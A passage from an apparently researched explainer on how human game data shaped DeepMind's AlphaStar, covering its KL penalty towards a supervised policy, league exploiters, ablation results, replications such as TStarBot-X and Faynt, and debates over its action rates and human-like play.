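The strategy statistic *z* covers only what an agent builds, not how it moves an army, when it retreats, or where it looks, so many different games can share the same *z*. The KL penalty covers all of these decisions because it compares the agent's action probabilities with the supervised policy's throughout the game.

The penalty applies to situations from the agent's own games. In each situation, the supervised policy computes its own probability for each action, and the training program moves the agent's probabilities closer to those. The supervised policy also takes *z* as an input, so both networks presumably receive the same plan. Otherwise the agent would incur a penalty for following an unusual plan.

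The paper and its Methods section don't state the penalty's coefficient, the order of the two policies in the divergence, or whether the penalty is stronger early in the game. Vinyals and colleagues refer readers to supplementary files for these details, one with pseudocode and another with the network's design and settings. Their phrase "the KL divergence between the supervised and current policy" could mean either order.

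The order makes a difference to what the penalty can prevent. Suppose the supervised policy chooses flying units 20% of the time and ground units 80%, and the agent gradually gives up flying units:

| Agent's probability of choosing flying units | KL(supervised‖agent) | KL(agent‖supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001% | 2.26 | 0.22 |

Suppose the supervised policy builds ground units 80% of the time and flying units 20%. KL(supervised‖agent) grows without limit as the agent's probability of building flying units approaches zero, but KL(agent‖supervised) levels off at ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Under the second penalty, an agent that gains enough from ground units to offset that amount can drop flying units entirely.

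The team says its use of human data keeps "a wide variety of relevant modes of play" in training. That aim fits KL(supervised‖agent) better, but it doesn't prove the team used that order, since the random choice of *z* also helps preserve variety. With KL(agent‖supervised), the penalty would mainly keep the agent away from strange actions, and mainly *z* would keep different strategies in use.

In either form, the penalty can't maintain skills the agent never uses, because it applies only in situations the agent reaches. If an agent stops building flying units, the penalty can push it to build them again, but can't train it to fly them until it has built some. The pseudo-rewards help by bringing the agent into situations it would otherwise not reach.

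### Where did the penalty come from?

The technique grew out of distillation, in which one neural network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Vinyals and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, which used distillation to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one. Vinyals later led the AlphaStar team with Silver.

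The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a single correct answer. If a human player chose to expand, an ordinary training example records only that choice. From a teacher that assigns 0.6 to expanding, 0.35 to attacking and 0.05 to retreating, the student also learns that attacking was a reasonable alternative.

The AlphaStar paper cites two works from late 2015 for its KL penalty, both of which applied the idea to game-playing agents. In *Policy Distillation*, Andrei Rusu and colleagues trained a student to match agents that had already learned to play Atari games, including a single student that learned several games from different teachers. *Actor-Mimic*, by Emilio Parisotto, Jimmy Ba and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, also trained one network on several games, guided by expert networks. Notes by Yekun (2019) list "policy distillation" among the parts of AlphaStar's reinforcement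 learning.

AlphaStar uses distillation for a different purpose than the two earlier works, which trained students to match expert teachers. Its teacher is a supervised policy that plays at 3,699 MMR, and the student's main task is to win, which eventually makes it much stronger than the teacher. If the penalty helps, it does so by keeping the student from forgetting options or picking up habits that work only against its current opponents, not by giving it a better player to imitate.

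Other researchers had already penalised a network for diverging from a pretrained model. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a network to predict the next note in existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. A network trained only on the rules could satisfy them with dull or repetitive music, so they added a KL penalty for diverging from the original network. As with AlphaStar, the reward left out much of what the designers wanted to preserve.

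These earlier papers don't show which policy comes first in AlphaStar's KL penalty, because they use opposite orders. *Policy Distillation* puts the teacher first, as in KL(supervised‖agent), while *Sequence Tutor* puts the learner first.

Vinyals and colleagues also mention AlphaGo as a precedent, since it too began with a policy that imitated people. However, the AlphaGo team described no KL penalty in self-play.

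### Where does the supervised policy return in the league?

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at a time and kept a growing collection of their frozen copies. According to DeepMind's October announcement of the Grandmaster result (2019), the league started only from agents trained by supervised learning and used none from earlier experiments. All of the nearly 900 players the league produced therefore descended from imitations of human play.

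For some agents, this descent was short. The team divided the twelve into types with different opponents and different rules for starting again:

| Type | Number | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy to the league | Return to the supervised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Themselves, one another and past players | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents, current or past | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
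| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents, which played on the ladder, have to become good against every opponent, so resetting them would throw away what they had learned. Exploiters have a narrower job. A main exploiter looks for a weakness in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Once an exploiter succeeds, its frozen copy stays in the league so the main agents can keep practising against it.

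Resetting the exploiter then pushes it toward a different strategy. An exploiter that had just succeeded with an early air attack would probably continue refining that attack if it kept its weights. A reset restores the full variety of the supervised policy, and since the main agents may already have learned to stop the air attack, training may favor another strategy. A league exploiter produces four frozen copies on average before a reset, which gives it longer to develop a strategy.

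An exploiter that has just been reset to the supervised policy will lose almost every game to a strong main agent, so it can't learn much from playing one. When its chance of winning is below 20%, the program can match it with earlier versions of the main agents instead, choosing each in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the exploiter's chance of beating that version. A version it beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 5% of the time gets about 0.05, so it plays the first about five times as often. As the exploiter improves, it moves on to stronger versions.

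This gives human data an indirect effect on the main agents, beyond the penalty and pseudo-rewards in their own training. Even late in the 44 days of league training, they kept facing new opponents that had recently started from human play. Those opponents didn't necessarily play like people by the time they joined the league, since they had trained for up to billions of steps to find weaknesses. But they had started from strategies that people use, so they should have been more likely to find the weaknesses a human opponent would find.

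### What is left of the human data in a match?

AlphaStar's network has 139 million weights, but once trained it needs only 55 million of them to play a game, partly because it doesn't use the value functions during a match.

AlphaStar doesn't run its supervised policy during a match, whereas AlphaGo's search used its supervised policy in every game. Because AlphaStar has no search, human games influence its play only through its trained weights.

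The team had also prepared the agents to play on the ladder without *z*. They set *z* to zero in some of the supervised training, then let agents play some of their league games without it. In those games the agent could choose its own strategy, but the KL penalty still drew its actions toward the supervised policy.

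## How much of AlphaStar's strength came from human data?

Vinyals and colleagues measured what human games contributed by training versions of AlphaStar that used them in fewer ways and rating each against a fixed set of opponents. The version without human data rated below StarCraft II's easiest built-in bot, and the version with all of it rated nearly 1,400 points higher. But the experiment was small, and some of its design choices probably favoured agents that had learned from humans.

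### The ablation

The experiment used one map and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games. Reinforcement learning ran for at most 10 billion steps, with main agents but no exploiters. Half of the training games were self-play against the current agent, and half were against past versions, mostly the ones that were hardest to beat.

| Version | Test Elo | Gain over the row above | Expected win rate against the row above |
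|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | – | – |
| Supervised policy alone | 936 | 787 | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy's weights | 1,020 | 84 | 58% |
| Same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 | 83% |
| Same, plus the KL penalty and *z* | 1,540 | 140 | 64% |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, the game's Very Easy bot has 418, and its Elite bot has 603. The win rates in the table come from the team's formula, which divides the rating gap by 400 and applies the standard normal cumulative distribution function. These rates are only rough estimates. For example, the formula gives the supervised policy an 80% chance of beating the Elite bot, but the fine-tuned supervised policy won 96% of its Protoss games against that bot.

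The most surprising result is the 84-point gain for the version of AlphaStar that used human games only for its starting weights. That version was barely better than the imitation agent it started from, whereas the same approach gave AlphaGo a reinforced policy that beat its supervised policy in more than 80% of games.

Adding the KL penalty raised the rating by 380 points, while adding both kinds of exploiter to the complete agent raised its rating by 284, from 1,540 to 1,824. The penalty's gain was larger, but exploiters are meant to remove weaknesses that an average rating can hide.

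AlphaStar's strength also seems to depend on combining human data with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone reached 149 Elo and imitation alone reached 936, but together they reached 1,540. Assigning a fixed share of that strength to either one therefore makes little sense.

Ratings on the online ladder show a similar pattern over the full training run. The supervised policies averaged 3,699 MMR and the final agents averaged 6,053 (6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg). At a gap of 2,354 points, the supervised policy would win fewer than one game in 10,000. League training produced that whole gain, but it used human data throughout, so we can't infer from the gain what reinforcement learning could have done without that data.

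### What does the ablation leave open?

Starting weights, the KL penalty and *z* could each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, but the team reports only four. It added the penalty before *z*, and this order affects how much credit each one gets. If, for example, *z* without the penalty would have reached 1,350, then adding *z* first would have gained 330 points and adding the penalty afterwards only 190, the reverse of the published ranking. Their effects probably overlap, because both keep an agent practising strategies that it would otherwise drop.

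The small gain without the penalty also has more than one possible explanation. The agent may have forgotten useful human strategies, which would fit the team's argument about exploration, or it may have become much better at beating itself and its past versions without improving against anyone else. Either would result in a low test rating. The paper doesn't report how many times the team trained each version, so part of the 84 points could also be chance.

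AlphaStar's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so a run of ten billion steps would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full league. Such a short run favours an agent that starts with useful habits. AlphaGo Zero was also weaker at first than a network trained on human games, but overtook it within a day. An agent that starts StarCraft from random play might take weeks to start improving, or might never improve, and a two-day experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

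The choice of test opponents may also favour human data. The opponents included the agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies and 40 agents descended from the supervised policy (the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters from full league training). An agent that the KL penalty keeps near human play has practised against similar strategies, but an agent trained from scratch may never have faced them.

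This can't explain the whole gap. The agent without human data rated 269 points below the scripted Very Easy bot, which doesn't imitate anyone. The exact number is uncertain, because it's hard to measure how weak an agent is when it loses nearly all its games, but a competent player with unusual habits would surely have done better. Opponents with human-like strategies were also a reasonable test for an agent meant to beat people.

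Earlier results suggest the same. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) reports that the baseline agent DeepMind published with its StarCraft II research tools in 2017 couldn't beat even the easiest built-in bot. But that agent also had a harder interface, because it had to select units by their position on the screen, while AlphaStar could pick them from a list. For the simple task of building up an economy at the start of a game, Liu counts about 3.5 × 10^16 possible actions with screen positions and 1.7 × 10^7 with a list. The agents he trained on this task learned much faster with the list. Some of AlphaStar's improvement over the 2017 agent therefore came from an easier interface.

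The ablation also removed human data without replacing it. Without *z* and its pseudo-rewards, the agent presumably learned only from wins, draws and losses. An agent trained without human games but with handcrafted rewards for intermediate progress would have been a much stronger competitor, but the team didn't report one.

### What did other teams find when they rebuilt AlphaStar?

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent rebuilt much of AlphaStar with 144 GPUs and trained an agent to play Zerg against Zerg on a single map. They trained a supervised policy on 309,571 replays and found that its strength depended heavily on how they used the replays.

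When the network learned from the replays in their original proportions, it beat the Elite bot in 68% of games. The team then made two very common kinds of action rarer in the training data and rare actions more common, which raised the win rate to 85%. Fine-tuning on 1,500 replays involving players above 6,200 MMR raised it to 90%. The reweighting probably helped because a few rare decisions, such as putting up a key building, matter far more than most actions. A network that predicts routine actions well can have a low average loss and still get these decisions wrong.

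Han and colleagues next tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league at a smaller scale, with one main agent and four exploiters. They kept the KL penalty and the rewards for matching *z*. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and trained on them at 1/30. The main agent kept improving, but in several repetitions it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, using either Zerglings or Roaches, ground units that take few resources to build. Human data was therefore not enough to keep the agent's strategies varied.

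The Zerg-versus-Zerg match-up may partly explain TStarBot-X's narrow range of units. In replays of AlphaStar's games against humans, the team found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent also relied on a narrow set of units against other Zerg players: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. It used a few others only against Terran and Protoss. A league with all three races gives an agent more reasons to vary its army, and TStarBot-X's league had only one.

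The Tencent team responded by adding more human knowledge. They fine-tuned six copies of the supervised policy on replays that featured particular units or strategies, and used them as starting points for specialised exploiters. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as a rule to prepare defences after seeing the opponent's flying units. When a rule applied, a KL term pulled the main agent towards the rule's action. In week-long comparisons, the specialised exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, while the rules helped only a little.

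Han and colleagues also suspected that the penalty for departing from the supervised policy was holding their main agent back. Their supervised policy was weaker than DeepMind's. It lost some games to Platinum-league players, while AlphaStar's had reached Diamond, one league higher. An agent that must stay close to a weak player has less room to improve. After 42 days of training, they added a penalty, applied only during the first four minutes of each game, for departing from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier. The agent then improved noticeably faster.

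This result is compatible with their explanation but doesn't test it. Their published training objective still includes the penalty towards the supervised policy after the change. They ran no comparison that removed only this penalty, or only *z*, so the TStarBot-X results can't confirm the 380 and 140 points in DeepMind's ablation.

After 57 days, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four invited players, two in the Master league and two Grandmasters. That is impressive for a much smaller system, but it helped that the agent had no camera restriction and that both Master players, who specialised in other races, had to play Zerg.

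*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* describes a smaller version of AlphaStar that can run on an ordinary commercial machine. It reports that the code ran as expected but that the final performance was "not ideal". This is weak evidence about whether the methods work, because the project had so little computing power.

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021) describes a Protoss agent trained on one consumer GPU in about ten days. The agent first learned to imitate about 18,000 games on one map, and reinforcement learning then improved it significantly. Its opponents were the game's scripted bots, so the improvement isn't comparable with the 84 points in DeepMind's test. The result does show that reinforcement learning can build on imitation without a large league.

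Liu, who also led the work on mini-AlphaStar, thinks DeepMind used too much human data. He accepts that the rewards for matching *z* improved learning and that the KL penalty made it more stable, but argues that both discourage an agent from discovering new tactics. He would prefer to use human games only to learn the starting policy, or not at all, and points to AlphaGo Zero as a precedent. His concern about new tactics is reasonable, but the ablation tested an agent that used human games only for its starting policy, and at that budget it was 520 points weaker than the full method. A system without the penalty and *z* would need another way to guide exploration.

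### Which complex games have agents learned without human games?

OpenAI Five is the most important evidence that an agent can learn a long game with hidden information without human data. It learned Dota 2, a team game in which each player controls a hero, through self-play without imitating human games. Vinyals and colleagues report that it beat 99.4% of online players, close to AlphaStar's 99.8% in StarCraft II.

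Other game-playing agents have also done without human games, but each had something else to make learning easier:

| System | Game | What helped it learn or play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Handcrafted rewards, some scripted behaviour, simplified rules, a limited set of heroes, no camera restriction | Beat a professional team |
| DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents | Quake III Arena | A population of agents whose intermediate rewards evolved during training | Human-level play |
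| TStarBot1, Tencent's earlier agent | StarCraft II | Handcrafted high-level actions | Beat the built-in bots |

The descriptions of the first two systems come from the AlphaStar paper, and DeepMind had an interest in stressing how OpenAI Five differed from its own work. The differences still matter. Rewarding an agent for destroying a building gives it useful feedback long before it can win a game. The agent doesn't have to learn any part of the play that a script handles. High-level actions reduce the number of choices it has to make, because one choice can stand for a whole sequence of clicks.

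Han and colleagues list 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 CPU cores for training OpenAI Five, compared with 3,072 TPU cores and 50,400 CPU cores for AlphaStar. The chips differ too much for an exact comparison, but both systems used enormous amounts of computing power, so OpenAI Five doesn't show that an agent can learn such a game from scratch with modest resources.

These systems cast doubt on whether expert play in StarCraft II requires human data. They don't show that AlphaStar would have succeeded without it under its own conditions, with the full rules, a camera and no handcrafted rewards. DeepMind's ablation is more direct evidence about AlphaStar, and it suggests that without human data AlphaStar would have needed either much longer training or help from another source.

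Fighting games are an easier case because they give quicker feedback. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a console game in which two characters try to knock each other off a platform. The agents learned from experience, without imitating human players, and could compete with professionals and even beat them. An exchange of blows in Melee lasts seconds, so an agent can find something useful by chance far more often than in StarCraft.

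### The same recipe in 2026

Even in Melee, later work returned to human data. Vlad Firoiu, who led the 2017 work, later built Slippi-AI, which imitates human replays and then improves through self-play with a KL penalty towards the supervised policy. This is AlphaStar's basic method without *z* or a league of exploiters.

*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) builds on Slippi-AI and gives much more detail about the penalty. Faynt comes in two sizes, with 10 million and 75 million weights, and each network can play all 26 of the game's characters. Both learned first from about 840,000 ranked human games.

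As with TStarBot-X, the choice of human games made a large difference. After general imitation, the team continued training on winning play by highly ranked players, and also taught the small network to match the large one's output. In a set of 152 games against other agents, the small network's win rate rose from 32% to 70%, and the large network's from 45% to 81%. The improved small network still predicted human players in general slightly less accurately than the original large one, but it won far more games, so imitating the right players helped more than predicting the average player slightly better.

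Reinforcement learning then used a shaped reward. Taking one of the opponent's lives earned 1 point, each percentage point of damage earned 0.01, and smaller terms discouraged bad positioning. The team combined the loss from this reward with up to three KL penalties:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{supervised}) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{supervised}\,\|\,\text{learner}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{recent}\,\|\,\text{learner})$$

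Here "recent" is the policy that played the latest batch of training games, so the last term only limits how fast the learner changes. The first two KL terms hold it near human play. The team trained the large network once, with a tight penalty. It trained the small network with the same penalty, then continued from one of the resulting versions with a much looser one:

| | Large network, tight penalty | Small network, tight penalty | Small network, loose penalty |
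|---|---|---|---|
| *w*, weight on the reward | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| λ₁, KL(learner‖supervised) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| λ₂, KL(supervised‖learner) | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| β, KL(recent‖learner) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wins against one of Slippi-AI's strongest specialists | 2 of 12 | 4 of 34 | 12 of 12 |

After 45 hours of training under the tight penalty, the small network's KL divergence from the supervised policy was only 0.0043 nats per decision. For a choice between two equally likely actions, that is like shifting the probabilities from 50–50 to about 55–45. Another 1,067 training steps raised the divergence only to 0.0047 and did not clearly improve play.

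The loose setting makes λ₁ a hundred times smaller relative to the weight on the reward. The divergence rose to 0.14 nats, the same as moving a two-way choice from 50–50 to about 76–24. Within eleven hours, the network took less than a third as much damage as before against MIMIC, an agent that imitates human players.

The tight penalty may have been holding the network back, as Han and colleagues suspected of their own agent, but Janati and colleagues can't say which change ended the stall. They also changed the reward's time horizon, removed the game's built-in bot from training and reset the optimiser. Two sister runs with λ₁ and λ₂ at 0.01 and 0.03 also improved greatly, and all three won every one of their 50 test games against two of Slippi-AI's other versions, so the exact weight seems to matter little within that range.

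These results are consistent with the 380-point gain from the penalty in AlphaStar. A penalty that helps at one weight can hurt at another, and DeepMind's figure covers only the weight it chose. Melee's shaped reward also gives an agent feedback every few seconds, so it depends less on a human reference to find good play.

Faynt's headline result is that the small network won 240 of 244 games against 14 Slippi-AI versions when both sides used the same character. The large network won 149. The comparison is lopsided, because those opponents act with a delay of 21 or 24 frames, about 0.35 to 0.4 seconds, and Faynt has no added delay. Slippi-AI's developers also supplied a version without a delay, which makes a fairer opponent:

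| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 23 of 68 wins | 68 of 68 wins |
| Large network | 25 of 68 wins | 58 of 68 wins |

As in AlphaStar, imitation produced a competent player and reinforcement learning made it much stronger. Janati and colleagues didn't train a version from scratch. The closest comparison is their match against seven of the 2017 Melee agents, with no added delay on either side. The small network won all 238 games and the large one won 234. These wins can't be credited to human data alone, because network design and training had improved over the nine years between the two projects.

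Faynt also suggests what human games can supply that self-play didn't. All of its reinforcement learning used the character Fox on both sides. The small network still won 427 of 534 games (80%) with characters that its Slippi-AI opponents weren't built to play, while those opponents used characters they had trained for. The opponents' delay inflates the score, and training with Fox may have improved the network's timing and positioning in general. But human replays were the network's only direct training on the other 25 characters.

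## Did human data keep AlphaStar's play human-like?

Training on human games could have made AlphaStar play like a person, but so could the limits DeepMind set on its view of the map, rate of action and reaction speed. An agent limited to a few actions per second will play more slowly than most StarCraft bots whatever it learned from, so slow play alone doesn't show that human data had any effect. The preliminary version from December 2018 helps separate the two influences because it also learned from human games but had much looser limits.

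### The demonstration matches

In December 2018 the preliminary version played Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, two professionals from Team Liquid, and beat each of them 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race these agents had trained for. The agents received the attributes of every visible unit on the map at once, without using a camera. DeepMind compared this to playing with a zoomed-out view.

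AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for the professional player MaNa and 678 for TLO, another professional. DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's low rate partly to its having begun by copying human play. It also reported that the agents switched their attention between parts of the game about 30 times per minute, much like the two professionals, although the interface didn't require it. MaNa described "a very human style of gameplay", but added that the match had shown him how much he relies on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

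An average APM can hide short bursts of faster play. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* summarises an essay by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who found that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second. According to the post, the fastest human can't stay above 500 for more than a second or two. Five seconds at 1,000 APM is about 83 actions, so an agent that plays at 211 APM for the rest of the minute still averages 277.

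Five days after announcing the results, DeepMind updated its post to clarify that rapid-fire hotkeys and the way TLO assigned units to groups had inflated his action rate, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. DeepMind still concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Bursts of fast actions matter because the balance between units depends partly on how well people can control them. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an article from the research group AI Impacts, argues that a large army of Stalkers should lose to a large army of Immortals, but can win if the player controls each Stalker well enough. Young's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* admires AlphaStar but objects to claims that made its speed and perception sound human.

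A former semi-professional player in the AI Impacts discussion thinks this dispute focuses on the wrong issue. The player argues that people can physically click much faster than they do in real games, but they are slowed down by working out what to do. On this view, AlphaStar's bursts show that it decides faster, which is also what separates professionals from amateurs. That is a reasonable defence of the victories, but it doesn't support the claim that the play was human-like, because people don't make dozens of good decisions in five seconds.

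### Did imitation teach AlphaStar to waste clicks?

Pietikäinen argued that the bursts come from spam clicking, StarCraft players' habit of repeating commands that have no further effect. In Boing Boing's account of his argument, AlphaStar picked up the habit from human replays and couldn't unlearn it, so DeepMind had to loosen the limits on the agent's speed, and the agent used the extra speed for superhuman control in battles. If he was right, human data made AlphaStar's play less human-like.

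The argument was speculative. A reader in the forum thread *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* pointed out that Pietikäinen described himself as a layman and hadn't tested the claim on DeepMind's published replays. Someone replying to *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* objected that useless clicks don't win battles, so the explanation works only if the agent later turned them into useful ones, whereas Pietikäinen seemed to be saying that it never stopped making useless clicks. Instead of setting looser limits, DeepMind could also have removed redundant clicks from the training data or given the agent a small penalty for each action.

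DeepMind confirmed in its clarification that AlphaStar had bursts of useful actions, but didn't explain why the limits allowed them. The version that played on the ladder in 2019 is better evidence on whether an agent trained on human replays can stop wasting clicks.

### Tighter limits on the ladder

For the ladder, DeepMind worked out new match conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's developer. Vinyals and colleagues describe three main limits:

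- The agent sees the game through a camera that it has to move. For enemy units outside the camera's view, it learns only the owner, the type and the position. Some actions, such as placing a building, work only inside the view.
- It can take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute.
- In live games, about 110 milliseconds pass between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also decides in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, so it can react late to a surprise.

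The camera made the game harder. Supervised agents without it won 96% of their games against the built-in Elite bot, and those with it won 87%.

Even with these limits, AlphaStar had information that a person would have to infer or remember. Vinyals and colleagues list as examples the armour upgrades of visible enemy units, the time until a unit can attack again, and units hidden behind others on the screen. TLO said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that in a fight between 32 units and 31, AlphaStar might be able to tell it had the advantage. He considered such cases marginal because people judge fights well by intuition.

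The team compared AlphaStar's action rates with those of human players in ladder games. StarCraft II reports both total actions and effective actions, which leave out redundant ones. The difference between the two averages gives an estimate of how much each side wasted:

| Race and player | Average APM | Average effective APM | Redundant share | 99.9th percentile, effective APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
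| Terran, AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 9% | 487 |
| Terran, humans | 260 | 174 | 33% | 671 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 9% | 503 |
| Protoss, humans | 234 | 165 | 29% | 739 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 19% | 655 |
| Zerg, humans | 317 | 205 | 35% | 1,259 |

These rates can exceed 264 because the game counts actions differently from DeepMind's limiter. Rock Paper Shotgun cautioned that comparing peak APM ignores the actions that people waste. AlphaStar's peaks are also lower than the human ones in effective APM, which excludes wasted actions, but its average effective APM is slightly higher for all three races.

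AlphaStar's final agents wasted a much smaller share of their actions than people did, despite the imitation and the KL penalty, so imitating people didn't permanently leave them with the habit of wasting actions. The team also played the supervised agent against itself under various action limits and found that the chosen limit didn't affect its performance, so even an agent trained only to imitate people could play normally within that limit.

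These results don't show what happened in December 2018. The new limit counts only non-duplicate actions, so the agent may have been able to repeat a command without using up its allowance. Such a rule would remove the problem Pietikäinen described, whether or not the earlier version had it.

### Did the limits or the human games shape its strategies?

TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's style was "a little bit degenerate" before DeepMind limited its actions per minute (APM). The agent would often favour a single type of unit and end the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies very soon after the limit was introduced. The agents in the demonstration matches had also trained on human games first, so that training alone hadn't prevented the narrow style.

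The team also varied the action limit in the small-scale setup it had used to test human data, and the results fit his account. All the agents below apparently used human data in the same way, and only the action limit changed:

| Action limit, relative to the final one | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on actions made almost no difference, but removing it lowered the agent's rating by 148 points, even though an agent with no limit could still choose to act slowly. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions spent their training perfecting unit control and explored fewer strategies. The experiment measured playing strength, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

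Human games probably gave the agent strategies that it was unlikely to find by itself, and action limits reduced the advantage of abandoning them for fast unit control. Both claims are guesses, because DeepMind also changed the league, the camera and the length of training between the two versions. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan had expected the old strategies to falter under a tighter limit, and suggested capping bursts at 700 APM, roughly MaNa's level. The final Protoss agent's highest recorded rate was 621 APM.

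### "Because of the human prior"

AlphaStar's final interface still allowed actions that are difficult or impossible for a person. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, while people have to assign units to numbered control groups beforehand. It could also target places outside the camera's view more accurately than people can, although it was less accurate than people inside the view. (Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar can't act outside its camera view, but the paper's Methods section rules this out only for certain actions.)

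Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities" "because of the human prior". This is plausible because human replays contain few orders to arbitrary collections of units scattered across the map. The supervised policy should therefore give such orders a low probability, and the KL penalty would then discourage the agent from issuing them.

The AlphaStar paper cites a statement by TLO as its evidence. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but didn't feel superhuman, and that it was better than people in some respects and worse in others. When AlphaStar played with the camera, it didn't always catch everything if he attacked in several places at once, which he said felt "more human-like". He thought the conditions were very fair.

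TLO doesn't mention selecting units across the map or targeting places outside the camera's view. He was a member of the AlphaStar team, a co-author of the paper and an adviser on the limits, so his assessment isn't independent. An expert's impression is useful evidence about how a game feels to play, but an opponent can't see which units the agent selected with each command or why it didn't select others.

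There are other reasons why the agent might not have used these abilities. Unusual selections may rarely help, especially when each one uses up part of a small allowance of actions. An experiment could test the human prior against this alternative:

1. Define a selection that a person couldn't easily make, such as a set of off-screen units that no plausible control group contains.
2. Count these selections in human replays, in the supervised agent's games and in the final agent's games.
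3. Train more agents under the same limits but with a weaker KL penalty, or none, and count again.

If the count rose as the penalty fell, the human prior would be holding the agent back. If the count stayed low in agents of similar strength, the ability was probably just not worth using. DeepMind trained an agent that started from human play and had no KL penalty, but the paper gives only its rating. That agent may also have been too weak to find a use for the extra abilities. Outsiders could attempt part of step 2 with DeepMind's published ladder replays.

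### Which units did AlphaStar build?

An agent that plays like a human should also build armies like those people build. The team plotted the units that the supervised agent and the final agent built in Protoss self-play games. The plot doesn't include human players, so it can show how much the agent's choices changed during league training, but not whether they moved away from what people build.

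Vinyals and colleagues also tracked 17 types of Protoss unit over the 44 days of training. The mix changed over time, which they take as a sign of "diverse strategic progression". But they note that the exploiters, unlike the main agents, rapidly tried out different armies, so much of the variety in the league came from agents that never played on the ladder. Tencent's TStarBot-X team found that the AlphaStar agent that did play on the ladder used a narrow set of units in Zerg against Zerg games.

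AlphaStar's mix of units could change without its play becoming less human-like, because human strategies change too. In the 2018 league, early agents favoured risky rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. Later agents dropped these and built stronger economies with extra workers, or sacrificed two Oracles (flying units) to disrupt the opponent's economy. DeepMind compared this to how human players had replaced older strategies since the game's release. After losing, TLO said that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", so he recognised the strategies but was surprised by how AlphaStar used them.

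### What did players find odd?

The clearest example of play unlike a human's comes from the demonstration period. After the ten defeats, MaNa beat a prototype that used a camera and had trained for only seven days. He attacked with drops, in which a flying transport unloads troops inside the opponent's base. Irpan describes AlphaStar wasting time moving its army back and forth across the map. One commenter in the AI Impacts discussion adds that the agent could have built a single Phoenix to shoot down the transport, but instead followed it with three Oracles, which can't attack flying units.

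According to the same commenter, the agents on the ladder made similar mistakes. They scouted little, didn't switch to new unit types mid-game, and sometimes got "utterly confused in ways a human wouldn't". This is weak evidence, because the commenter cites no particular ladder games and doesn't say which version of AlphaStar played them, and DeepMind also tested supervised and half-trained agents on the ladder. But TLO, who had reason to present AlphaStar favourably, also told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had seen it make many mistakes, such as destroying its own units with an area attack.

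AlphaStar could make such errors even if human data strongly influenced its play, because the supervised policy may be little help in situations that are rare in human games.

Human-looking behaviour doesn't have to come from imitation either. TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar used one unit to plug a gap it had left in a defensive wall. Vinyals credited this to reinforcement learning, especially to the exploiters, which would have slipped through any opening. Human players plug gaps for the same reason, so the agent could have copied the trick from replays, rediscovered it, or copied it and kept it because it worked.

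### The missing measurements

The AlphaStar paper doesn't report how often the final agent chooses the action a person chose in the same situation. It also doesn't give the final KL divergence between the agent and the supervised policy, although training minimised it throughout. Faynt's developers published this number for their Melee agent, and chess researchers have measured how often self-taught engines choose human moves. For AlphaStar, the published evidence on how human-like its play was consists mostly of action rates and observers' impressions.

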